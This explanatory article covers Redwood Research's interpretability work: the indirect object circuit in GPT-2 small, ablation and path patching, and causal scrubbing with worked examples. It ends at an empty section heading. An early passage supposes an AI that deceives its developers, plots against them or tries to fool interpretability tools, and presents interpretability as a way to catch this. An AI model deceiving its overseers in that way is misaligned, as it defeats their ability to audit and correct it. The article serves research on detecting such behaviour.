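# Redwood Research's interpretability work: the indirect object circuit, causal scrubbing and why it stopped

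## Redwood's turn to interpretability and the ideas it started from

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out which algorithm its internal parts carry out. Training sets the network's many numerical parameters, but nobody writes down the procedure they implement, so researchers have to reverse-engineer it, much as a programmer might try to recover source code from a compiled program. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on this problem from late 2021 to early 2023. Its researchers produced a detailed account of how one small language model picks the right name in a sentence, and developed causal scrubbing, a method for scoring such accounts. The scores were lower than they had hoped, and Redwood moved on to other work.

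Buck Shlegeris was Redwood's chief technology officer during those years and is now its chief executive. Much of the public record of why Redwood entered and left the field comes from a four-hour conversation between him and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, released in January 2026.

### Two research directions

Redwood began AI safety research in mid-2021, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Its first project used a language model that continued snippets of fan fiction. Redwood wanted a classifier reliable enough to catch every continuation that described an injury. Contractors searched for text that fooled the classifier, and the team trained the classifier on what they found, which is called adversarial training. In late 2021 the team decided that the project had gone pretty well, though Shlegeris now thinks that judgement was premature. It then split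 its research in two, with one half continuing adversarial training and the other starting on interpretability.

Redwood made the move when it did in good part because Anthropic, the AI company, had shared unpublished work by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and his collaborators. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) released that work in December as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and sat on Redwood's board, was also talking to the team a lot at the time. Shlegeris recalls that Christiano thought the move was pretty reasonable and had some initial ideas for research directions. Shlegeris also had a personal reason, which he has since come to regret. He thought he was strong at inventing mathematical concepts and the experiments to go with them, and interpretability seemed well suited to those skills.

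Shlegeris says that with extremely good interpretability, a developer could check whether an AI was plotting against its makers and, if it was, not deploy it. Observing the AI's behaviour may not be enough to find this out. When Redwood Research advertised a research programme in October 2022, the organisers hoped that mature techniques would distinguish between two systems with identical outputs on the whole training dataset, where one was helpful for the right reasons and the other because it was deceiving its developers. A test that uses only those inputs and outputs can't tell the two systems apart.

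The ambition to turn a network into code that people can understand was older than Redwood. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes Olah's hope that researchers could produce such code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the model. They could then audit a system before deployment, and throw it out and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. Hubinger wrote that such an audit could help a lot as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools. Redwood had in mind the harder case, in which the AI is trying to deceive them. An explanation that covers most of a behaviour may not be enough then, since the part it leaves out could be the part that matters.

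### How a transformer predicts the next word

These models are transformers, the architecture behind most modern language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. If each word counts as one token, a good model given the fragment "Ms Tanner was late, so we phoned Ms" will predict "Tanner".

It does so by computing one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has about 50,000 tokens. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. If the model gave that token probability p, its loss is −ln p, which is 0.69 when "Tanner" had a probability of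 50% and 4.6 when it had 1%. Training adjusts the network's numbers, over a great deal of text, to lower the average loss.

Between the input and the logits lies the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token at that position, and every later layer adds its output to it. At the end it is simply a sum:

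final vector = token encoding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a linear function of this sum, so a researcher can ask how much any single term added to the logit for "Tanner". Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and later layers read what earlier layers write to it.

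Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that position. To update the final "Ms", it multiplies the query there by the key at each position so far, number by number, and adds up the products. A large total means a good match. The head converts these totals into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the values. It then multiplies this average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at the final "Ms". The queries and keys determine where the head copies from, while the values and the fourth matrix determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues emphasized this separation because it lets researchers study the two halves of a head separately.

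Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, then multiply again and add the result to the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues had much less success with them, and this was the main weakness of the approach. They built their theory on toy models with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention.

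Even there, their understanding was limited. For a model with a single attention layer, they could write out exactly how each head changes each prediction, but the resulting table has about 2.5 billion entries per head. They compared this to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully known but there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

### Circuits and induction heads

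A computational graph shows a calculation as a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is an operation, and each arrow carries the output of one operation into another. Researchers can draw any transformer this way and choose the level of detail, so a node might be a whole layer, one attention head, or one head at one token position. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour.

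The induction head was the example that made circuits in language models look promising. It follows the rule that after "A B ... A" the next token is probably "B". In the sentence about Ms Tanner, A is "Ms" and B is "Tanner". Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models do this with a pair of heads working in sequence:

1. At the position of "Tanner", a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies what it finds there. The stream at "Tanner" now also carries the information that the preceding token was "Ms".
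2. At the final "Ms", a head in the second layer forms a query for "Ms". The key at "Tanner" comes from the information that the first head copied, so the two match, and the second head attends to "Tanner".
3. The value at that position carries the identity of the token, and the second head's output raises the logit for "Tanner".

A model with one attention layer cannot do this, because the second step uses the output of the first. Its heads rely instead on fixed associations between an earlier token, the present token and the next one, which cause a characteristic kind of error. A head that makes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" more likely must also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely.

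Elhage and colleagues tested the account by running the two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless on such text, yet the heads still attended to the right places. This result is good evidence for the rule, but weaker evidence of how much of the model's prediction on ordinary text the rule explains. Much of Redwood's later work addressed that second question.

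### Three ways to remove a component

Researchers use ablation to test whether a behaviour depends on a component. They replace the component's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs on a given input, and see what changes. The result depends heavily on the replacement they choose.

Suppose the only possible answers are "Tanner" and "Archer", and each is right on half of the prompts. A head outputs a single number, which is 12 when the right answer is "Tanner" and 8 when it is "Archer". The rest of the model subtracts 10 and uses the result as the logit for "Tanner" minus the logit for "Archer". The intact model then gives the right name a logit 2 higher than the wrong name on every prompt.

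| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing (12 or 8, matching the prompt) | 0.13 |
| Zero | 0 | 5.00 |
| Mean | 10, the average over prompts | 0.69 |
| Resampling | 12 or 8, taken from a random prompt | 1.13 |

With zero ablation the difference becomes −10, and the model is almost certain of "Archer" on every prompt. Its loss is about 10 on one half of the prompts and about 0 on the other. Most of this damage comes from deleting the constant 10, which was the same on every prompt and so carried no information about which name to pick. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general objection that zero is an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component.

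Mean ablation leaves the model undecided between the two names, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Resampling gives it the right number half the time, by chance, and the wrong number otherwise. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both methods delete the information that varies between prompts and preserve what is constant, so an experimenter can isolate one task from, say, general processing of grammar.

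Mean ablation and resampling still differ. The head in the example never outputs 10, so mean ablation gives the later parts of the model a value they never normally receive. This is harmless in a sum this simple, but its effect in a real network is harder to predict. Resampling uses only values that the head does output, but it replaces true information with false, which is why its loss is worse than that of a coin toss. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson proposed another option, using the constant that gives the lowest loss, which in this example is the mean.

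Redwood's researchers built causal scrubbing on resampling, and stated their preference for it in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*. Whether resampling is the right choice is not settled, however.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits work best on the group of inputs researchers extracted them from. With resampling, every model showed a small advantage. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, and with zero ablation it vanished. It came from the substituted activations, not from real specialisation of the circuits.

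### The programme from December 2021 to early 2023

Greenblatt arrived around December 2021, when Redwood was running a three-week machine learning bootcamp for about 40 people who wanted to do AI safety research. He wrote teaching material for it, spent some time on the theory of adversarial training, and then switched to interpretability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall several lines of work in 2022. Shlegeris led the one that became causal scrubbing, and the Alignment Research Center worked in parallel on what it means for an explanation to represent a model accurately. Greenblatt led a mostly unpublished attempt to break the predictions of very small models into simpler terms. Other colleagues traced the indirect object circuit, the mechanism a model uses to pick the right name.

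In October 2022 Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), a group that included Shlegeris, published *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. Polysemanticity is the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated features of the input, which makes a neuron an awkward unit of explanation. The paper defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it. If wᵢ is the vector that represents feature i, then

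Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature whose vector is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and two features with identical vectors have ½ each. In the group's toy model, the best allocation gives each of the most important features a full dimension, has moderately important ones share dimensions, and leaves out the least important. Sharing is more common when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely present. The toy model assumes that features are independent and that the researchers know them in advance. Nobody has such features for a real language model, but the result suggests that mixed-up neurons are a product of efficient training rather than an accident.

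The same month, Redwood announced REMIX, a paid research programme in Berkeley with 30 to 50 places, planned for December and January. Redwood lists the programme's first run as the winter of 2022–23. Participants would spend a week learning Redwood's software and repeating its earlier results, then work in small groups to explain other behaviours, probably in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious results because it expected a common standard of evidence to let many people work in parallel without overwhelming the organisers with unreliable claims.

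Shlegeris warned in the announcement, some weeks before his larger doubts of December 2022, that Redwood had picked the behaviours it studied because they looked easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who searches for his keys only where the light is good. Early attempts to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was" had turned up a huge number of small effects, and he guessed that this was closer to what language models mostly do. He still thought the easy cases were worth studying. The indirect object circuit was the most developed of them.

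## How GPT-2 small picks the right name: the indirect object circuit

Given the fragment "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien, Shlegeris and two colleagues traced the attention heads behind this prediction. They called the task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of the second clause and "John" is its subject. A simple rule that solves the task is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

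The team generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random and varying which name came first. Over 100,000 examples, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's mean probability was only 49%, so much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

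### Path patching

Ablating a head shows whether the answer depends on it, but not how. The head might change the logits directly, or it might change what a later head attends to. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, which can be the final vector in the residual stream or an input to another head.

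The method needs a replacement sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name occurs twice there, so the sentence has no single right answer. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store every head's output.
2. Run it again on the original sentence, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence and hold every other head at its original output. The MLP layers recompute as usual. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
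3. Run the original sentence once more, with the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute. The change in the logit difference measures the importance of that connection.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 rules out any route through them. The team averaged each result over more than 200 sentence pairs. They began with the final vector as the receiver, found the heads that affected it directly, then made those heads the receivers and repeated the search.

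Redwood later turned this search tool into a way of testing claims. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, let a researcher name any set of paths from input to output as the ones that matter. Their software duplicates shared parts of the computational graph until every path has its own copy of the input. It then feeds the original text to the important paths and a different text to all the others. If δ measures how far apart two outputs are, the score is

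average unexplained effect = E[δ(original output, patched output)]

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect ÷ average effect when no path counts as important)

They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers, with 0% set by the claim that the two induction heads don't matter. The simple account, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head, explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths on which first-layer heads read the token at their own position raised this to 48.6%, so even the best-known circuit in the field was more complicated than its usual description. Other researchers adopted the technique, and *The Same But Different* (2024) calls it the most standard and widely accepted one in mechanistic interpretability.

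### From the output back to the names

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
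| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
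| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly matter once the name movers are gone |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Patching their direct route to the output caused a large drop in the logit difference, and on average they put 59% of their attention on the right name. The team also checked what these heads would copy if they put all their attention on a single name. They took the vector at that name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So these heads' weights copy names in general, not just on the prompts in the study.

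That leaves the question of why they attend to "Mary" and not "John". Their queries depend on the four S-inhibition heads, which turned out to carry two signals: the name "John" itself, and the position where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences with one signal changed. A simple sum described the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

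Each signal is 1 when it matches the original sentence and −1 when it points to the other name. The name signal is 0 when the names are unrelated. The mean error was 7% of the baseline. With both signals inverted, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal matters more than the name signal, so the heads mostly pass along which position to avoid.

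The pointer comes from the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word next to it, using the two-step mechanism that completes "Ms Tanner", but here their output marks a position instead of predicting the next word. Changing only the position information in these two classes of heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the names had less than 8% of that effect. The team ran out of time for some checks, including whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens.

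### Heads that oppose the answer, and heads in reserve

The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction is costly in training. (Later work found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is already predicting.)

When the team knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, as other heads now supplied the answer. The team labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a cutoff they described as arbitrary. Four behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the others varied more in what they did, such as copying both names equally. The team suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network, but they did not test this.

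Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such heads don't switch on at all. They vary the strength λ of the signal from an upstream component, from 1 in the intact model through 0, where the signal is gone, to −1, where it is reversed. A downstream component's contribution then follows a straight line:

contribution = own part + γλ

If γ is negative, the component already opposes the signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes that opposition, which looks like compensation. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fit such a line, all with a negative γ. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' observation that knocking out the name movers turned the effect of head 10.7 from negative to positive. But most of the new evidence comes from a true-or-false task in other models, and three of the ten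 heads did not fit, so I would not treat the puzzle as solved.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues kept its heads and mean-ablated the others, using averages over the three-name sentences. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved a useful clue, namely that some name occurs twice. Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, F for the average logit difference, and C∖K for the circuit with a set of heads K knocked out. The three criteria are:

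- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other heads for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. This figure overstates how much the circuit explains, for two reasons. First, F is an average, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that errors in opposite directions cancel when results are averaged before being compared. Second, the team left every MLP layer intact. Knocking out all of them except the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, and knocking out the first alone had a similar effect. The 26 heads therefore cannot do the task without the MLP layers, whose role the paper does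 not explain.

The circuit fails the completeness test. The gap between circuit and model stayed small when K was chosen at random or set to a whole class of heads. But a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to widen the gap, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

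Backup heads show why completeness is hard to establish. The model still works when the three name movers are knocked out, so a complete circuit must include the backups in order to work without them too. Yet the backups have little effect in the intact model, and the team found them only by knocking out the name movers. Knocking out other heads might expose more. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million subsets, too many to test.

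In one of the paper's comparisons, judging circuits on faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the less clear-cut ones, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. But when the team knocked out whole classes of heads, the simpler circuit's behaviour diverged from the model's.

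The circuit passes the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K. For backup head 9.0, the score changed from 0.45 to 0.41.

### Changing the prompt

If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" and found that the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The prediction was correct, although they acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

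They had tested only the model on such prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit as well, using 200 prompts of each kind. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so 1 is ideal.

| Mentions of the right name | Model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
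| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does better than the model it is meant to explain, so it is not faithful to that model. The knockouts cause this by leaving only the second "John" with a path through the duplicate-token heads, so the experiment itself supplies the name to avoid. In the full model, the second "Mary" also triggers duplicate detection, and S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the two.

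When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they recovered all the original heads, with 92% and 85% overlap in the connections, and concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. I think this supports the list of parts more than the algorithm. The algorithm, "drop any repeated name", gives no answer when both names repeat, yet the model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time on their prompts with two mentions of each name.

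A more recent audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of 300 prompts right, and describes this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported. This is lower than the original 99.3% baseline, but the two scores measure different things. The 99.3% is how often the model ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it ranks another word above both. The audit let the model generate text and required the first word to be "Mary", so a continuation such as "the" counted as a failure. A lower score is unsurprising given the mean probability of 49% for the right name. Much of the shortfall came from prompts about "the keys", which failed 93.3% of the time, against 7.5% for the other seven objects.

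### Statistical tests and other models

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict tests at the NeurIPS conference. The indirect object circuit failed all of them:

- A circuit equivalent to the model should outscore it on about half of all inputs. This one did so on 24%.
- With the circuit removed, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the model's. It was still related (p = 0.01).
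- No connection should be superfluous. The researchers could remove about 20% of them with little loss of faithfulness.

The tests can be passed, since two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all of them. The indirect object circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. It therefore picks out something real, but it isn't isolated from the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues caution that such results depend on the experimental set-up. They replaced missing inputs with activations from sentences with other names rather than with averages.

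The grouping into classes has some independent support. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) swapped weights between pairs of heads, because heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They then scored groupings on how well they kept similar heads together, where higher is better. The published classes scored 0.21, and random groupings scored −0.28. They also tested whether AI agents could work out the heads' roles from experiments, but Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agents, could already recite the circuit from memory. The task is still a common benchmark for automatic circuit finders, including *IBCircuit* (2026), but it is too well known to be a good test of AI agents doing research.

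It is less clear how far this account applies beyond GPT-2 small. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models by removing a small part of the activations at the second "John", at the final token, or at both. In GPT-2 small, removal at the second "John" alone reduced the model's score for telling the two names apart to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The five larger models seem to have more than one way to find the right name, since the same removal left their scores at 0.76 to 0.88, and the scores fell to 0.55 or below only after removal at both positions.

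Even models of the same size differ. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, looked for the fewest heads that carry the answer at the final token. They took pairs of prompts with different repeated names and gave the chosen heads their outputs from the partner prompt. A set of heads passed if the model then preferred the partner's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models of the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. (Three heads is not a rival to 26, since this experiment leaves out everything that happens before the final token.)

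He and colleagues also followed ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random seed. Some ended with one head carrying the answer and others with two, three or possibly five. Within one run, the share of prompts on which the best single head was enough fell from 93% to 29%, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. A circuit found at one point in training may therefore be out of date a few checkpoints later, even if the model's accuracy stays high.

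## Causal scrubbing: scoring an explanation by what it says can be swapped

Wang and colleagues had to design their own tests for the indirect object circuit, and the circuit did well on some and badly on others. Redwood wanted a standard procedure that would score any precisely stated explanation with a single number. *Causal scrubbing* (2022) introduced one, based on the idea that an explanation implies which differences between inputs don't matter to each part of a model. If a head only detects whether a name occurs twice, its activation on one sentence with a repeated name should work equally well in another such sentence. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once and measures how much worse the model performs.

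### The three parts of a hypothesis

The researcher starts with a dataset D and a function f that gives a number for each input, usually the model's loss. Each input includes its correct label, so f covers both the model and the scoring. The aim is to explain the average of f over D. A hypothesis is then a triple (G, I, c):

- **G** is a computational graph that computes f. Researchers may redraw the model as they like, for example by splitting a sum into its terms or merging several heads into one node, as long as the result is the same on every input.
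- **I** is the interpretation, a second graph whose nodes compute features that people can understand, such as "the first number exceeds 3".
- **c** maps each node of I to a different node of G. Wherever an arrow joins two nodes in I, an arrow must join the corresponding nodes in G. The input of I maps to the input of G, and likewise for the outputs.

Any node of G without a counterpart in I counts as unimportant. The mapping implies only that two inputs with the same value at a node of I are interchangeable at the matching node of G, and the method tests this claim. The mapping does not specify what "the first number exceeds 3" looks like as an activation.

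### The algorithm, worked by hand

In the example from *Causal scrubbing*, each input consists of three numbers and a label. Components A, B and C feed into D, and the loss compares D's output with the label. Under the hypothesis, A tests whether the first number exceeds 3, B does the same for the second number, D computes "A or B", and C is irrelevant. The first two inputs below come from the paper, and the other two were added to make a small dataset.

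| Input | First number above 3? | Second number above 3? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (5, 6, 7) | Yes | Yes | True |
| Q = (8, 0, 4) | Yes | No | True |
| R = (1, 9, 2) | No | Yes | True |
| S = (2, 1, 3) | No | No | False |

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Pick a reference input at random, say P. The scrubbed model has to match its label, True.
2. "A or B" is true of P, so pick any input of which it is also true. That could be P, Q or R. Say it is R.
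3. For A, pick an input that agrees with R about the first number, say S. For B, pick one that agrees with R about the second number, say P. For C, pick any input at all, say Q.
4. Do the same for what A and B read. A should depend only on the first number, so it gets 2 from S, and its other two numbers come from a random input. B gets 6 from P and the rest from another random input.
5. Compute A, B and D from these values and compare the result with True.

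If the hypothesis is correct, A gives "no", B gives "yes" and D gives "yes", which matches the label. The choices in step 3 must agree with R rather than P because R has already replaced P at D. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many runs. When a node has several unimportant inputs, the algorithm takes them all from the same random example. Otherwise the score would depend on how finely the researchers drew the graph.

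*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the same procedure mathematically. Every path through G gets its own copy of the input. Scrubbing draws these copies from the most random (maximum-entropy) distribution that keeps the values arriving at each node of I in their usual combinations. It therefore preserves the correlations named in the hypothesis and breaks as many others as it can.

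A false hypothesis would be that B is unimportant and D depends only on A. Causal scrubbing then takes B's activation from a random input, and half of the inputs have a second number above 3. The model still gets P and Q right, because A is enough for those inputs. On R and S it answers True half the time regardless of the label, so it gets half of those runs wrong. Its overall error rate rises from 0 to 25%, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

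Another false hypothesis passes because, in this dataset, the third number exceeds 3 exactly when the first one does. Suppose a researcher believes that A checks the third number, and draws A as a single node without specifying which numbers it reads. The permitted swaps are the same as before, so the score is perfect. Adding the input (7, 0, 1) would reveal the error. So would a more specific hypothesis in which A reads only the third number, since A would then receive its first number from a random input.

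### Why resample, and how to score the result

In the team's view, a component is unimportant if its activations carry no information relevant to the task, even if the rest of the model depends on their usual range and spread. Resampling tests for exactly this kind of unimportance, while zero and mean ablation can mislead.

In one of the team's examples, a model normally uses components M1 and M2 but has learned to switch to M3 when M2 outputs zero. If M2's average output is zero, both zero and mean ablation trigger the switch, and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling gives the model wrong values from M2, so performance drops. Mean ablation can also make a component look more or less useful than it is. If a model gives larger answers when a component's output is set to its mean, mean ablation makes the component look useful on data where the model's answers are already too high, and harmful where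 they are too low.

The score places the scrubbed loss on a scale between two reference points:

performance recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − intact loss)

One possible baseline is the model's loss after shuffling the labels. In the example above, shuffling gives an error rate of 37.5%. With error rates in place of losses, the score for the hypothesis that ignores B is (37.5 − 25) ÷ 37.5, or 33%. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't literally the fraction of a behaviour explained. It also depends heavily on the baseline.

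### Balancing brackets

Redwood first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It was 99.99% accurate on the test data, with a loss of 0.0003. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The team had already studied the model by hand and made three claims about it:

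1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 pass on whether the totals are equal and the string starts with an opening bracket. Head 2.1 passes on whether the right-to-left condition holds.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the position of the first bracket, where an earlier head has written the overall proportion of opening brackets.
3. Head 2.1 combines separate checks of the right-to-left condition at every position.

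| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

More detailed claims permit more swaps, so small errors add up. Testing the full hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Head 2.1 is especially sensitive because a sign of imbalance at any one position can make the model answer "unbalanced".

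These percentages look better than they are because the shuffled-label baseline has such a high loss, 4.30. The model is very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a model that always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.57, or 87% on this scale. The full hypothesis leaves a loss of 1.22, so the scrubbed model does worse than a constant guess. The team later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. They argued that the result was still meaningful because the scrubbed model is overconfident, and adjusting its confidence would probably put it well ahead of the constant guess. The scrubbed model's 82% accuracy supports them, since always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%.

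### Induction in a two-layer model

The second test, in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, used a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The team evaluated it on web text, at tokens after which induction often helps. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. The score is scaled to this gap of 0.053, so 0% means that the induction heads contribute nothing useful, whereas in the bracket test it corresponded to shuffled labels.

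In the simple account, the queries and values of the induction heads come straight from the token encodings, and the keys come from a head that copies the previous token. The team tested each part separately and then all together.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the first-layer heads' typical attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
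| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave the previous-token head and three "same-token" heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplify the same-token heads instead | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The improvements suggest what the earlier accounts left out. The model seems to match sequences of tokens rather than single ones, so a repeated "XA" is a stronger cue than a repeated "A". Three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, which produces much the same output as attending only to the current token. For the queries, the last account assumes that they attend only to the current token. The team accepted a score five percentage points lower to get this more specific explanation.

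Even 86% measures less than the word "explanation" suggests. The interpretation graph in this experiment is the model's own graph with some arrows removed, and its nodes have no human-readable features. Much like the path patching of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the experiment shows which paths carry the information that matters, but not what the model computes along them.

### The score for the indirect object circuit

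The original posts did not include a score for the indirect object circuit, but Variengien, one of the researchers who had traced it, later reported one in a comment. He ran two versions on 100 examples, replacing everything outside the hypothesis with activations from a sentence with the same template but random names.

In the first version he left every MLP layer on the circuit's paths alone, as the original study had done, and specified which heads feed which inputs of later heads. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference. In the second version he set stricter limits on how information reaches the name movers and moves between the circuit's heads, and the scrubbed model kept 22%. Results varied widely between examples, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points, so each average is uncertain by about six points.

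The original test had given 87%. Variengien gave two reasons for the gap: resampling does more damage than mean ablation on this task, and scrubbing selects paths rather than whole heads. In the original test, a name mover could receive correct information from an induction head along a route missing from the circuit diagram, but scrubbing removes that route. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, and that many other paths also matter.

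A few months after Redwood published the method, Shlegeris commented that it gives "numbers like 20% and 50%". These match Variengien's 22% and 50%, but Shlegeris attributes them to the induction and bracket experiments, whose published scores are 35% to 91% and 72% to 93% respectively. A different baseline could account for part of the difference. If scores were measured against the constant guess, the first bracket claim alone would score about 48%, though the full hypothesis would score far below zero. Shlegeris does not name a baseline or say which hypotheses he means, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

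### Where the method breaks down

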